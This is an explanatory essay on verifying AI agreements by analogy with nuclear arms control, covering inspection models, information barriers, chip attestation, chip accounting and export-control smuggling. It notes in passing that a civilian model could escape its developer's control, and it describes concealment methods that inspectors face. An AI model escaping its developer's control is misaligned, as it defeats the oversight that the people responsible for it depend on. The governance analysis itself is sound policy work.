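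The case for publication is strongest for safety methods, because everyone benefits if a rival's system is less likely to go wrong. But some of these methods are hard to share. Hatz cites Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The countries shared simple measures fairly easily, but complex ones required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information about its own weapons. In AI, a method for making models follow instructions may also make them more useful, and a filter against misuse may be easier to evade once it is published. Developers can test whether publication would weaken a filter by giving attackers a full description of it and seeing whether it still stops them. If it does, developers have little safety reason to keep it secret.

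The clearest evidence against secrecy in the nuclear record comes from accident reporting. In 1975, an accident at a Leningrad reactor damaged its fuel and exposed weaknesses in a design that the Chernobyl plant would also use. Soviet authorities kept the accident secret, and operators elsewhere didn't learn everything it had revealed about the design. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

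AI companies have also kept incidents to themselves. A hacker broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and took details about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. The company had concluded that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. Even so, other laboratories could have used a warning to check their own systems.

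California now requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't demand the reports under the state's records law, but the office must publish anonymised summaries. Regulators can therefore look for patterns without companies having to make public the details that an attacker could use. The best measure of the law's success will be how often one company has an accident of a kind that another has already reported.

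## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

Information that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also expose its weaknesses and secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who enter a factory to count one kind of missile, for example, will probably see other kinds, and what they see may be useful in a war. A company that reports an accident to a regulator can expect the law to protect its secrets, but rival states have no regulator above them, so each has to check for itself whether the other is complying.

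### When a deal is possible

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals fail to agree on arms control, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side look. They point out that an arms race costs both sides money they could save by agreeing on the likely outcome in advance, and ask why states still so often refuse inspection.

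In their model, state B could build a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent this. In each round, A can take some costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces, or it can offer B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to secretly spend money on the weapon. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out that B has the weapon. If it doesn't succeed in that round, A may detect it. Inspectors make detection more likely, but they may also learn things that would help A in a conflict.

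Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A offers it better terms in return. B must have no reason to cheat, and A must have no reason to exploit what its inspectors have learned. If inspections give A a military advantage, a deal is possible only when both of these conditions hold:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(N-W_B)-k$$

$$1+\delta W_A-k+\delta\,[\lambda N+(1-\lambda)C] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

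The values below are invented for illustration. Each round is worth 1 to the two sides together, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next round compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that a secret attempt succeeds within a round | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | 0.6 |
| k | Cost of an attempt | 0.45 |
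| N | What B would get from a conflict once it had the weapon | 8 |
| C | What B would get with no deal and no inspectors | 4 |
| W_A | What A would get from a conflict while its inspectors had access | 5.6 |
| W_B | What B would get from the same conflict | 3.9 |
| S | What the two sides save by avoiding that conflict | 0.5 |

The first condition is about secret cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from an attempt minus its cost, or 0.288. The left side is the most B can expect to lose when A finds out, or 0.306. The loss is larger, so B is better off not cheating.

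The second condition is that neither side gains by breaking the deal openly. A must do at least as well under the deal as it would by attacking using what its inspectors have learned. B must do at least as well as it would by expelling the inspectors and then arming. These two alternatives are worth 9.91 in total and the deal is worth 10, so the deal can satisfy both sides.

In this example, a conflict without inspections would have given A 5.5 and B 4, so the inspectors shifted 0.1 from B to A. If they shifted 0.3 instead, the alternatives would total 10.09 and no deal would be possible. Better detection would not help, because the second condition does not include τ. B could reduce the shift by offering less access, but only so far, because even with a shift of 0.1, A needs at least a 55 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If A's own satellites gave it a 50 percent chance, the two sides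 would not need inspectors.

The theory implies that if inspections revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect detection, A would learn of B's cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal, and both sides would have saved money until then. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. But the argument assumes that enough access could make detection perfect and that a deal wouldn't slow A's response. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about, and a government that had let its own projects lapse might need months to restart them.

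### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. He had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. In captured recordings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to him. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

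The two scholars conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. The evidence explains Iraq's behaviour well, but it doesn't support such confidence about what the United States would have done. It might have found other grounds for removing a government it had spent years trying to overthrow.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because a factory making civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors had managed to supervise Germany's forces after its defeat in 1918, but Britain would not accept such inspections. Its navy feared that inspections would reveal how far British stocks of war material had run down. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise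 to defend it.

A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile launchers. Two later rounds of talks dealt with medium-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. In the first round, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second, American officials designed a sensor for one Soviet factory that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The INF Treaty followed in 1987.

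This is the best of the tests because the rivals and the weapons stayed the same. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds and wanted better relations with the West, so the sensor does not fully explain the result. The stakes were high, since the three arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

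### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks of 1963, the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets became a dispute over the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Seismometers could record an underground nuclear explosion, but they couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, and doubtful cases might require a visit to the site. The Soviet Union had offered three visits a year in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", but later returned to it. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that the Americans had come down to 10 and then to seven, and that the talks were stuck with the two sides at three and seven.

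In 1958, scientists from eight countries, including both superpowers, estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the world's continents would look like an underground explosion of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* An explosion of that size has about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* also gave 100 a year as the possible upper figure.

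Suppose 20 ambiguous tremors occurred in the Soviet Union in one year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. Three visits would give them a 3 in 20, or 15 percent, chance of reaching the site of the test. Seven visits would raise the chance to 35 percent. The table varies these assumptions.

| Doubtful tremors | Secret tests among them | Chance of visiting at least one test with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
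|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 3 | 40% | 75% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 70% |

With 20 tremors, a single secret test would probably escape inspection under either proposal. A series of three would be much riskier, which matters because a new weapon design often takes more than one test. Even a small chance of exposure can deter a government if the consequences are bad enough. If the chance is 15 percent, the harm from exposure would have to be about 5.7 times the benefit of an undetected test. At 35 percent, it would have to be only 1.9 times the benefit. These percentages somewhat overstate the chance of exposure, because inspectors could visit the right place and still find no proof.

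Better seismology could partly replace visits. If instruments cut the number of ambiguous tremors from 20 to 10, three inspections would work almost as well as seven had before, and fewer foreigners would travel around the country. That mattered a great deal to the Soviet government, which, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, regarded checks on military activity without disarmament as espionage.

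The governments also disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to do, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a full ban. They settled for the partial ban of 1963, which covered only tests they could detect from a distance.

### Who decides what is adequate?

These calculations show what each number of inspections could achieve, but not how much risk a government should accept. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how the American standard changed with the beliefs of the people in office. In the first decade of the Cold War, many officials wanted "foolproof" verification. The strategists who shaped policy in the 1960s thought verification was "adequate" if it would deter militarily significant violations or reveal them in time to respond. Officials under President Reagan demanded "effective" verification, which was close to the "foolproof" standard,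 because they thought even minor cheating could help Moscow. Worse instruments can't explain this tougher standard, because American satellites had improved greatly since the 1960s.

Some of Reagan's officials demanded inspections because they were sure the Soviet Union would refuse. When the Senate debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, much of the public argument was about whether other countries could test in secret. Gallagher writes that some opponents privately wanted the United States to be free to test again, so no inspection scheme could have satisfied them.

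Coe and Vaynman disagree with accounts that make domestic politics the main obstacle. They argue that sceptics at home are hard to satisfy only because the trade-off leads rivals to refuse strict inspections. The INF Treaty supports them, since Reagan's officials accepted it once they had intrusive inspections. The 1999 vote supports Gallagher. Better inspections can win over people who fear cheating but not people who don't want the limit.

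Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws on Gallagher's work in his article for War on the Rocks. He gives the example of muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban assumed a cheater would have nearly ideal conditions, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, for instance over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon.

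### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's permitted use from its forbidden use, usually civilian from military. Integration is how deeply the technology is mixed into other military and civilian activity. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, and a closer look reveals more secrets if the technology is highly integrated.

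| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What this means for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High | Low | Satellites can count them |
| Uranium enrichment plants | Low | Low | Inspectors have to go inside but see few unrelated secrets |
| Biotechnology | Low | High | Inspectors have to go inside and may see valuable commercial processes |
| AI data centres | High for the building, low for the work inside | High | Satellites can find large sites, but not show what the chips are doing |

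A missile silo is a large fixed structure with one purpose, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley adds that talks on inspections for biological weapons failed not only because of the technology but also because of ordinary disputes, including one over export controls.

He places large AI data centres between the two. They are easy to notice because they need a lot of power and cooling. But the same chips can serve both a company's customers and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who studied their workload might learn how a leading developer trains its models.

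Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would need deep access and neither side could safely grant it. Their essay covers both current AI and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most economically valuable work. They reject an IAEA-style agency for the most general AI models. States accepted nuclear inspections, they argue, because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's forces, but inspectors might need an AI model's algorithms and training data to check it.

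This argument is strongest against a ban on military AI. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would not require inspectors to distinguish civilian from military work. The interwar powers had a similar option. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but civilians would have lost their cars and lorries. A limit on large training runs would also restrict civilian research, and inspectors would still be working close to commercial and military secrets.

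Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier for outsiders to recognise. The superpowers did this unintentionally with missiles. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads. The superpowers later moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easy to tell from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies agree to give military systems separate hardware, isolated networks or some technical mark. States would benefit because rivals would find it harder to disguise weapons as civilian products, and companies might join to keep access to government contracts.

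A government that wanted to deceive others would leave off a mark of this kind. Separate hardware and networks are more promising because they are harder to fake. But the proposal would do little about a civilian model that escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a pathogen.

### Answering one question and hiding the rest

Under managed access, inspectors enter a site, but the host may hide things unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a state to cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. The state can also let inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. Inspectors can then confirm what those rooms contain, though they may still have doubts about the covered equipment.

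States have widely used the routine form of managed access but have hardly used its most demanding form. In 2015, Iranian technicians took samples at the Parchin military site while the IAEA watched by camera. But NDU Press (2018) reported that no state had ever requested a "challenge inspection", which chemical-weapons inspectors carry out at a suspicious site when another member demands it. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains that under the 1996 test-ban treaty, a state wanting an inspection must persuade 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The council can't meet until the treaty takes effect.

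An information barrier goes further by keeping the raw measurement from the inspectors. A nuclear warhead gives off radiation that can reveal its design. A detector in a sealed box measures this radiation, and a simple computer compares it with agreed limits. The inspectors see only a green or red light. Green might mean that the container being inspected holds more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but it doesn't prove that the plutonium is part of a working warhead.

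American scientists showed such a system to Russian specialists in 2000, using a real plutonium weapon component. Britain and Norway later built one together and tested it in exercises, with a harmless radioactive source in place of the warhead. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead. One difficulty is that the host fears a hidden recorder in the box, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the light. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the solution "demonstrable control", which means the inspected side needs to know what the equipment can collect and what it has collected.

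Zero-knowledge checks avoid some of this problem because the secret measurement never exists in readable form. They show that two objects match without showing what either looks like. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a particular detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, and every other detector with whatever number would bring its total to about 1,000. If the inspected warhead matches the genuine one, the inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about its shape. A fake that lets only 250 neutrons through to the first detector gives a total of 950 there.

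The host could try to rig a set of detectors to suit the fake. To guard against this, the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the suspect warhead and which with a genuine one. A rigged set would then be paired with the wrong object half the time. After five independent rounds, the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

The inspectors also need at least one warhead they know is genuine. They might pick it at random from a deployed missile, since a state would be unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relied on. Scientists at Princeton and MIT have shown that checks of this kind work in the laboratory, but they used other objects in place of warheads.

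For AI, the nearest equivalent is chip attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement about the software it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. With suitable software, a chip might also sign a record of how much work it had done, without revealing the training data or the method. Such a record could support a declaration about a training run, but it wouldn't cover chips that the inspectors didn't know existed.

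Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips can already sign statements about their software. This feature is meant to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. Checking compliance with a treaty would be harder, because the suspect would be the chips' owner, with years of physical access and a government's resources. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys, which can be used to sign false statements, from Intel server processors.

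Daley writes that recent research has measured and reduced the information that leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it conjecture that a whole system for monitoring AI computing could protect secrets from a hostile state. Attestation therefore has working components, but nobody has shown that it could verify an agreement between rivals.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

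Daley asks what would happen if the United States and China agreed to declare large training runs in advance, without having to limit them. Chips would produce records that were hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence.

He argues that better monitoring could make such an agreement harder to reach. Records that seem harmless one at a time can reveal a lot together. A series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. AI can combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and data on electricity use. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn by running future systems on data handed over today.

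A government that fears spying may share less, which leaves the other side less sure that it is keeping the agreement. Opponents in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

In the numerical example, suppose new software raises the chance of detection from 60 to 90 percent but also raises the inspectors' military advantage from 0.1 to 0.3. Cheating becomes less attractive, but the deal is no longer possible because A would gain too much by exploiting what it had learned.

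Daley gives no historical case in which better monitoring ruined an agreement. The INF sensor helped one, because inspectors could use it to answer one question about each missile while learning little else. Daley proposes a similar remedy, which he calls "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Before relying on the equipment, the parties would test how much a rival could learn by repeating questions or combining the answers with other data.

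Daley also wants independent experts to test claims about cheating methods, so that opponents can't keep inventing new ones whenever agreement is near. The governments would start these tests before negotiating a treaty, as seismologists did for the test ban, but each round would be much shorter. He expects this to slow the cycle of suspicion without ending it, partly because no agreement can control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

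Letting the inspected side audit the monitoring equipment may make the equipment easier to fool, because that side learns exactly how it works. Warhead specialists have suggested building many identical devices, letting each side take apart a random sample, and using the rest. This kind of check would be much harder with an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and may come from a company that one of the rivals can pressure.

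## Can computer chips be controlled as uranium and plutonium are?

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so a limit on AI training would need a reliable count of chips as well as equipment that protects secrets. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by keeping accounts of plutonium and uranium. According to Hatz, several AI proposals apply the same approach to the supply chain for advanced chips, while critics object that AI is digital and hard to detect. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, but counting them does little to control existing models, and each year a developer needs fewer chips to train an equally capable model.

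### How inspectors account for plutonium

A nuclear plant's operator measures all the material that enters and leaves. At set intervals it also measures everything on site, and inspectors compare the result with the books. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + R - S) - E$$

Here *B* is the stock at the start of the period, *R* is what the plant received, *S* is what it shipped and *E* is the measured stock at the end.

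Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 400 kilograms, receives 250 and ships 300. It should have 350 kilograms left, but the operator finds 348.2, so 1.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. This needn't mean theft, because instruments are imperfect and some plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms, inspectors who accept a 5 percent rate of false alarms would investigate any gap above about 2.5 kilograms. They would not investigate this gap, but they would almost certainly notice the loss of 8 kilograms.

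At a plant with ten times the throughput and ten times the error, the alarm level would be about 25 kilograms. Someone who took 8 kilograms would have only a 13 percent chance of triggering the alarm. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls hiding a theft within measurement error "diversion into MUF". Its other examples of concealment include falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing fuel with dummies.

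Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement, and cameras show whether anyone has moved the container. Many measurements depend on radioactivity. Inspectors can identify plutonium by its neutrons, gamma rays and heat, and they can recognise spent fuel under water by its blue glow.

The IAEA's "significant quantities", 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235, are planning figures, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore says the agency is already chronically short of money. The choice of figure therefore depends on budgets and politics as well as physics.

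The timing of inspections depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match this conversion time. The estimates assume the worst case, in which the state already has a secret conversion plant and has built the rest of the weapon. On that assumption, the IAEA's usual goal of detecting diversion within about a month is too slow for plutonium metal.

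### Chips compared with fissile material

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training sites are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell to a buyer, regulators can count chips, and very few companies make them. The comparison between chips and fissile material is more mixed.

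| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A few kilograms matter | Factories make millions a year, and a frontier training run takes thousands |
| Producers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under export guidelines | One company at some steps of the supply chain |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation, and processing leaves traces | No radiation, but large sites use a great deal of power |
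| Resale | Governments license transfers | Distributors resell chips, and cloud companies rent them out |
| Lifetime | Thousands of years or more | Several years before newer chips make them uncompetitive |
| What remains after use | Spent fuel and traces that inspectors can analyse | An unchanged chip and a file that anyone can copy |

Chips are easier to count than uranium or plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. None are lost as residue in pipes, so an honest count should match the records exactly. To choose a significant quantity, negotiators could start from the training run they want to prevent. The 2023 chips in the earlier example each did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, would therefore take about 3,200 of these chips running for 90 days.

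Baker describes how inspectors could look for missing chips by picking serial numbers at random from the declared list and requiring the operator to produce those chips. If 3,200 chips had disappeared from a data centre that declared 100,000, a sample of fewer than 100 would have a 95 percent chance of including a missing one. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant cannot get such a clear answer with so little work.

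Sastry and colleagues concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing rather than being the material processed. Ordinary nuclear accounting tracks material, so the closer precedent is the 2015 agreement with Iran, under which the IAEA also monitored places where Iran made and stored centrifuges. Iran cut back this monitoring in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022. The IAEA then said it could no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran had.

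A gap in a chip register could be just as hard to fill. North Korea's plutonium work left traces that contradicted its declaration, but an ordinary chip carries no physical trace of the models it has trained. Inspectors would need a tamper-proof log in place before the training began.

The short useful life of chips partly makes up for this. Stolen plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but a smuggled chip loses much of its competitive value within a few years, so a country that depends on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling in new ones.

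### Baker's conditions

Baker argues that the main difficulties of checking large training runs could be reduced to levels nuclear arms control has already handled. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed their civilian nuclear sites, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. The superpowers also let inspectors count the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid the design. Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be below or close to that of nuclear safeguards.

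His scheme has several layers, so a cheat would have to defeat more than one. Inspectors would monitor chip-making machines and factory exits, sample chips in data centres and compare purchases of equipment with declared production. Satellites and short-notice inspections would help them look for undeclared sites.

The argument covers only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on three conditions.

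The first condition is a way of checking hardware that protects secrets, resists tampering and doesn't cost too much. This condition has not yet been met, because chip attestation has not been proven against a hostile government. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help data-centre operators locate their chips, but a treaty inspector would need a system that the owner couldn't switch off or deceive.

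The second is a limited inspection system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will. Baker points out that nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and expanded later. No international body yet keeps a register of AI chips or inspects them. Regulators are gaining some experience from European and Californian laws that make developers report certain information, but these laws don't provide for counting chips across borders.

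The third is that developers must not be able to get round the rules by using ordinary chips. This comes closest to holding. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule could exempt almost every computer. In early 2024, they considered it technically infeasible to spread training across huge numbers of gaming chips. Later that year, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents. The run used data-centre chips and took about 6 × 10²² operations, well under a hundredth of the European threshold. It shows that developers can spread a modest training run across distant sites, but not that gaming chips can replace a frontier cluster.

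To support his optimism, Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification system of each type has had no known major failure. But these systems have faced few hard tests. He found no case of a state trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under full safeguards. Finding undeclared sites is harder. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. In three of them, the investigation began mainly with tips from intelligence agencies, and the fourth was Iraq after its defeat in 1991. A chip agency would probably also need help from intelligence agencies to find a secret data centre.

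The paper by Sastry and colleagues has 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, and Baker did most of his research as an OpenAI contractor. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between two independent groups would be.

### Copying a model after training

Accounting for uranium works because a state that wants material for a second bomb has to enrich more uranium. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to model weights, because anyone who gets a copy can skip the expensive training. Even a perfect count of the developer's chips would not reveal the copying.

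Chip control still affects how many copies of a model someone can run. If each copy of the 140-gigabyte model described earlier needs three chips, a cluster of 10,000 chips could run more than 3,000 copies at once, while a thief with 30 could run ten. The number of copies matters if the danger comes from many AI agents working together, as in a sustained hacking campaign, but much less if one useful answer about a pathogen is enough to cause harm.

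### The shrinking number of chips

The IAEA's significant quantities have stayed the same since 1980 because plutonium hasn't become more explosive. But the amount of compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and training data. The table starts with a model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train, and assumes training becomes either three or six times as efficient each year. It uses the same 2023 chips throughout, so newer chips would reduce the numbers further.

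| Years later | Operations needed, threefold gains | Chips for a 90-day run | Operations needed, sixfold gains | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 540 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 |

A higher threshold has the same problem. If a dangerous ability first appears at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, a developer could reproduce it with 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

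These rates are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore improved 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so the sixfold rate is slightly above that range. At 1.8-fold a year, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take nearly four years.

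Comparing two models gives a rough check. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. That is a sixfold reduction in training computation in 21 months, or about 2.8 times a year. Other pairs would give different rates, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, which would make small secret projects less threatening than the table suggests.

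Smaller quantities are also harder to find. In the data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors would probably discover that 3,200 were missing with fewer than 100 checks. Finding a loss of 120 with the same confidence would take about 2,500 checks, and a loss of 15 about 18,000. Moore describes the same problem for plutonium, but AI inspectors would face it every year without anyone deciding to tighten the standard.

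Regulators could lower the threshold, if the law allowed it, but they would then have to supervise many more harmless projects. After three years of sixfold gains, they would have to look for anyone with two ordinary eight-chip servers. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. A threshold that rises with the frontier can therefore keep covering the leading models, but it can't stop other people from getting the dangerous abilities those models had a year earlier.

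Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 percent of the puzzles in a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and about 88 percent when it used 172 times as much computing. A rule based on training compute would have treated both results alike. Running a model longer takes chips, however, so chip control can limit how many people can do it, even when it can't limit who has the model.

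### Export controls and smuggling in 2025 and 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025, it extended the licence requirement to Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier limits. By August, the US government had agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent, and a rule in January 2026 made licences possible. Other countries will find it harder to enforce a control strictly if Washington allows exceptions in return for money.

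CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Even the lowest estimate is about three times the 3,200 chips needed for a three-month run of 10²⁵ operations, and the central figure is more than 40 times that number. But these chips went to many different buyers, and a large training run needs thousands connected together. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restriction.

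In December 2025, American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026, they charged three men with diverting servers to China through South-East Asia, alleging that the men had set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. The IAEA's list of concealment methods also includes dummy nuclear fuel. Inspectors would therefore have to test chips electronically as well as read their labels.

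Having a single manufacturer didn't prevent diversion either. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than two million pieces of silicon for AI chips made by TSMC.

Some developers could use chips abroad without smuggling them home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data. Their company had rented servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the finished model home, so customs searches for chips would not have detected the work.

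The controls still had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Control of the machines that make chips has worked better than control of the chips, probably because each machine is enormous and ASML knows every customer. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of one, which had not yet produced working chips. Sastry and colleagues had warned that restrictions would strengthen China's incentive to build its own supply chain.

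This is the record of an embargo, not of a safeguards system. China never agreed to the controls, and buyers elsewhere didn't have to declare their chips to an inspector every few months. The smuggling shows that governments can't rely on sales records and customs checks alone. A treaty with declared stocks and regular inspections might still work, but it would have to deal with the chips that had already disappeared.

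### Warning, counting and delay

Chip control is best suited to three uses. Governments can use it to learn early that a rival is preparing for a much larger training run, because the rival has to obtain chips, power and buildings first. They can also use it to confirm the size of a declared stock of chips, which would support an agreement to limit large data centres, and to delay a country or company that lacks a supplier. Sastry and colleagues think such measures may affect when an AI ability becomes widely available more than whether it does.

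Inspectors can't tell from a count of chips what a model is for or whether it is safe. Counting chips also offers little protection against small specialised models, because inspectors looking for clusters big enough to train a frontier model would miss them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train. That is below even the reporting threshold that an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set for models trained mainly on biological data, which was a thousandth of the general threshold.

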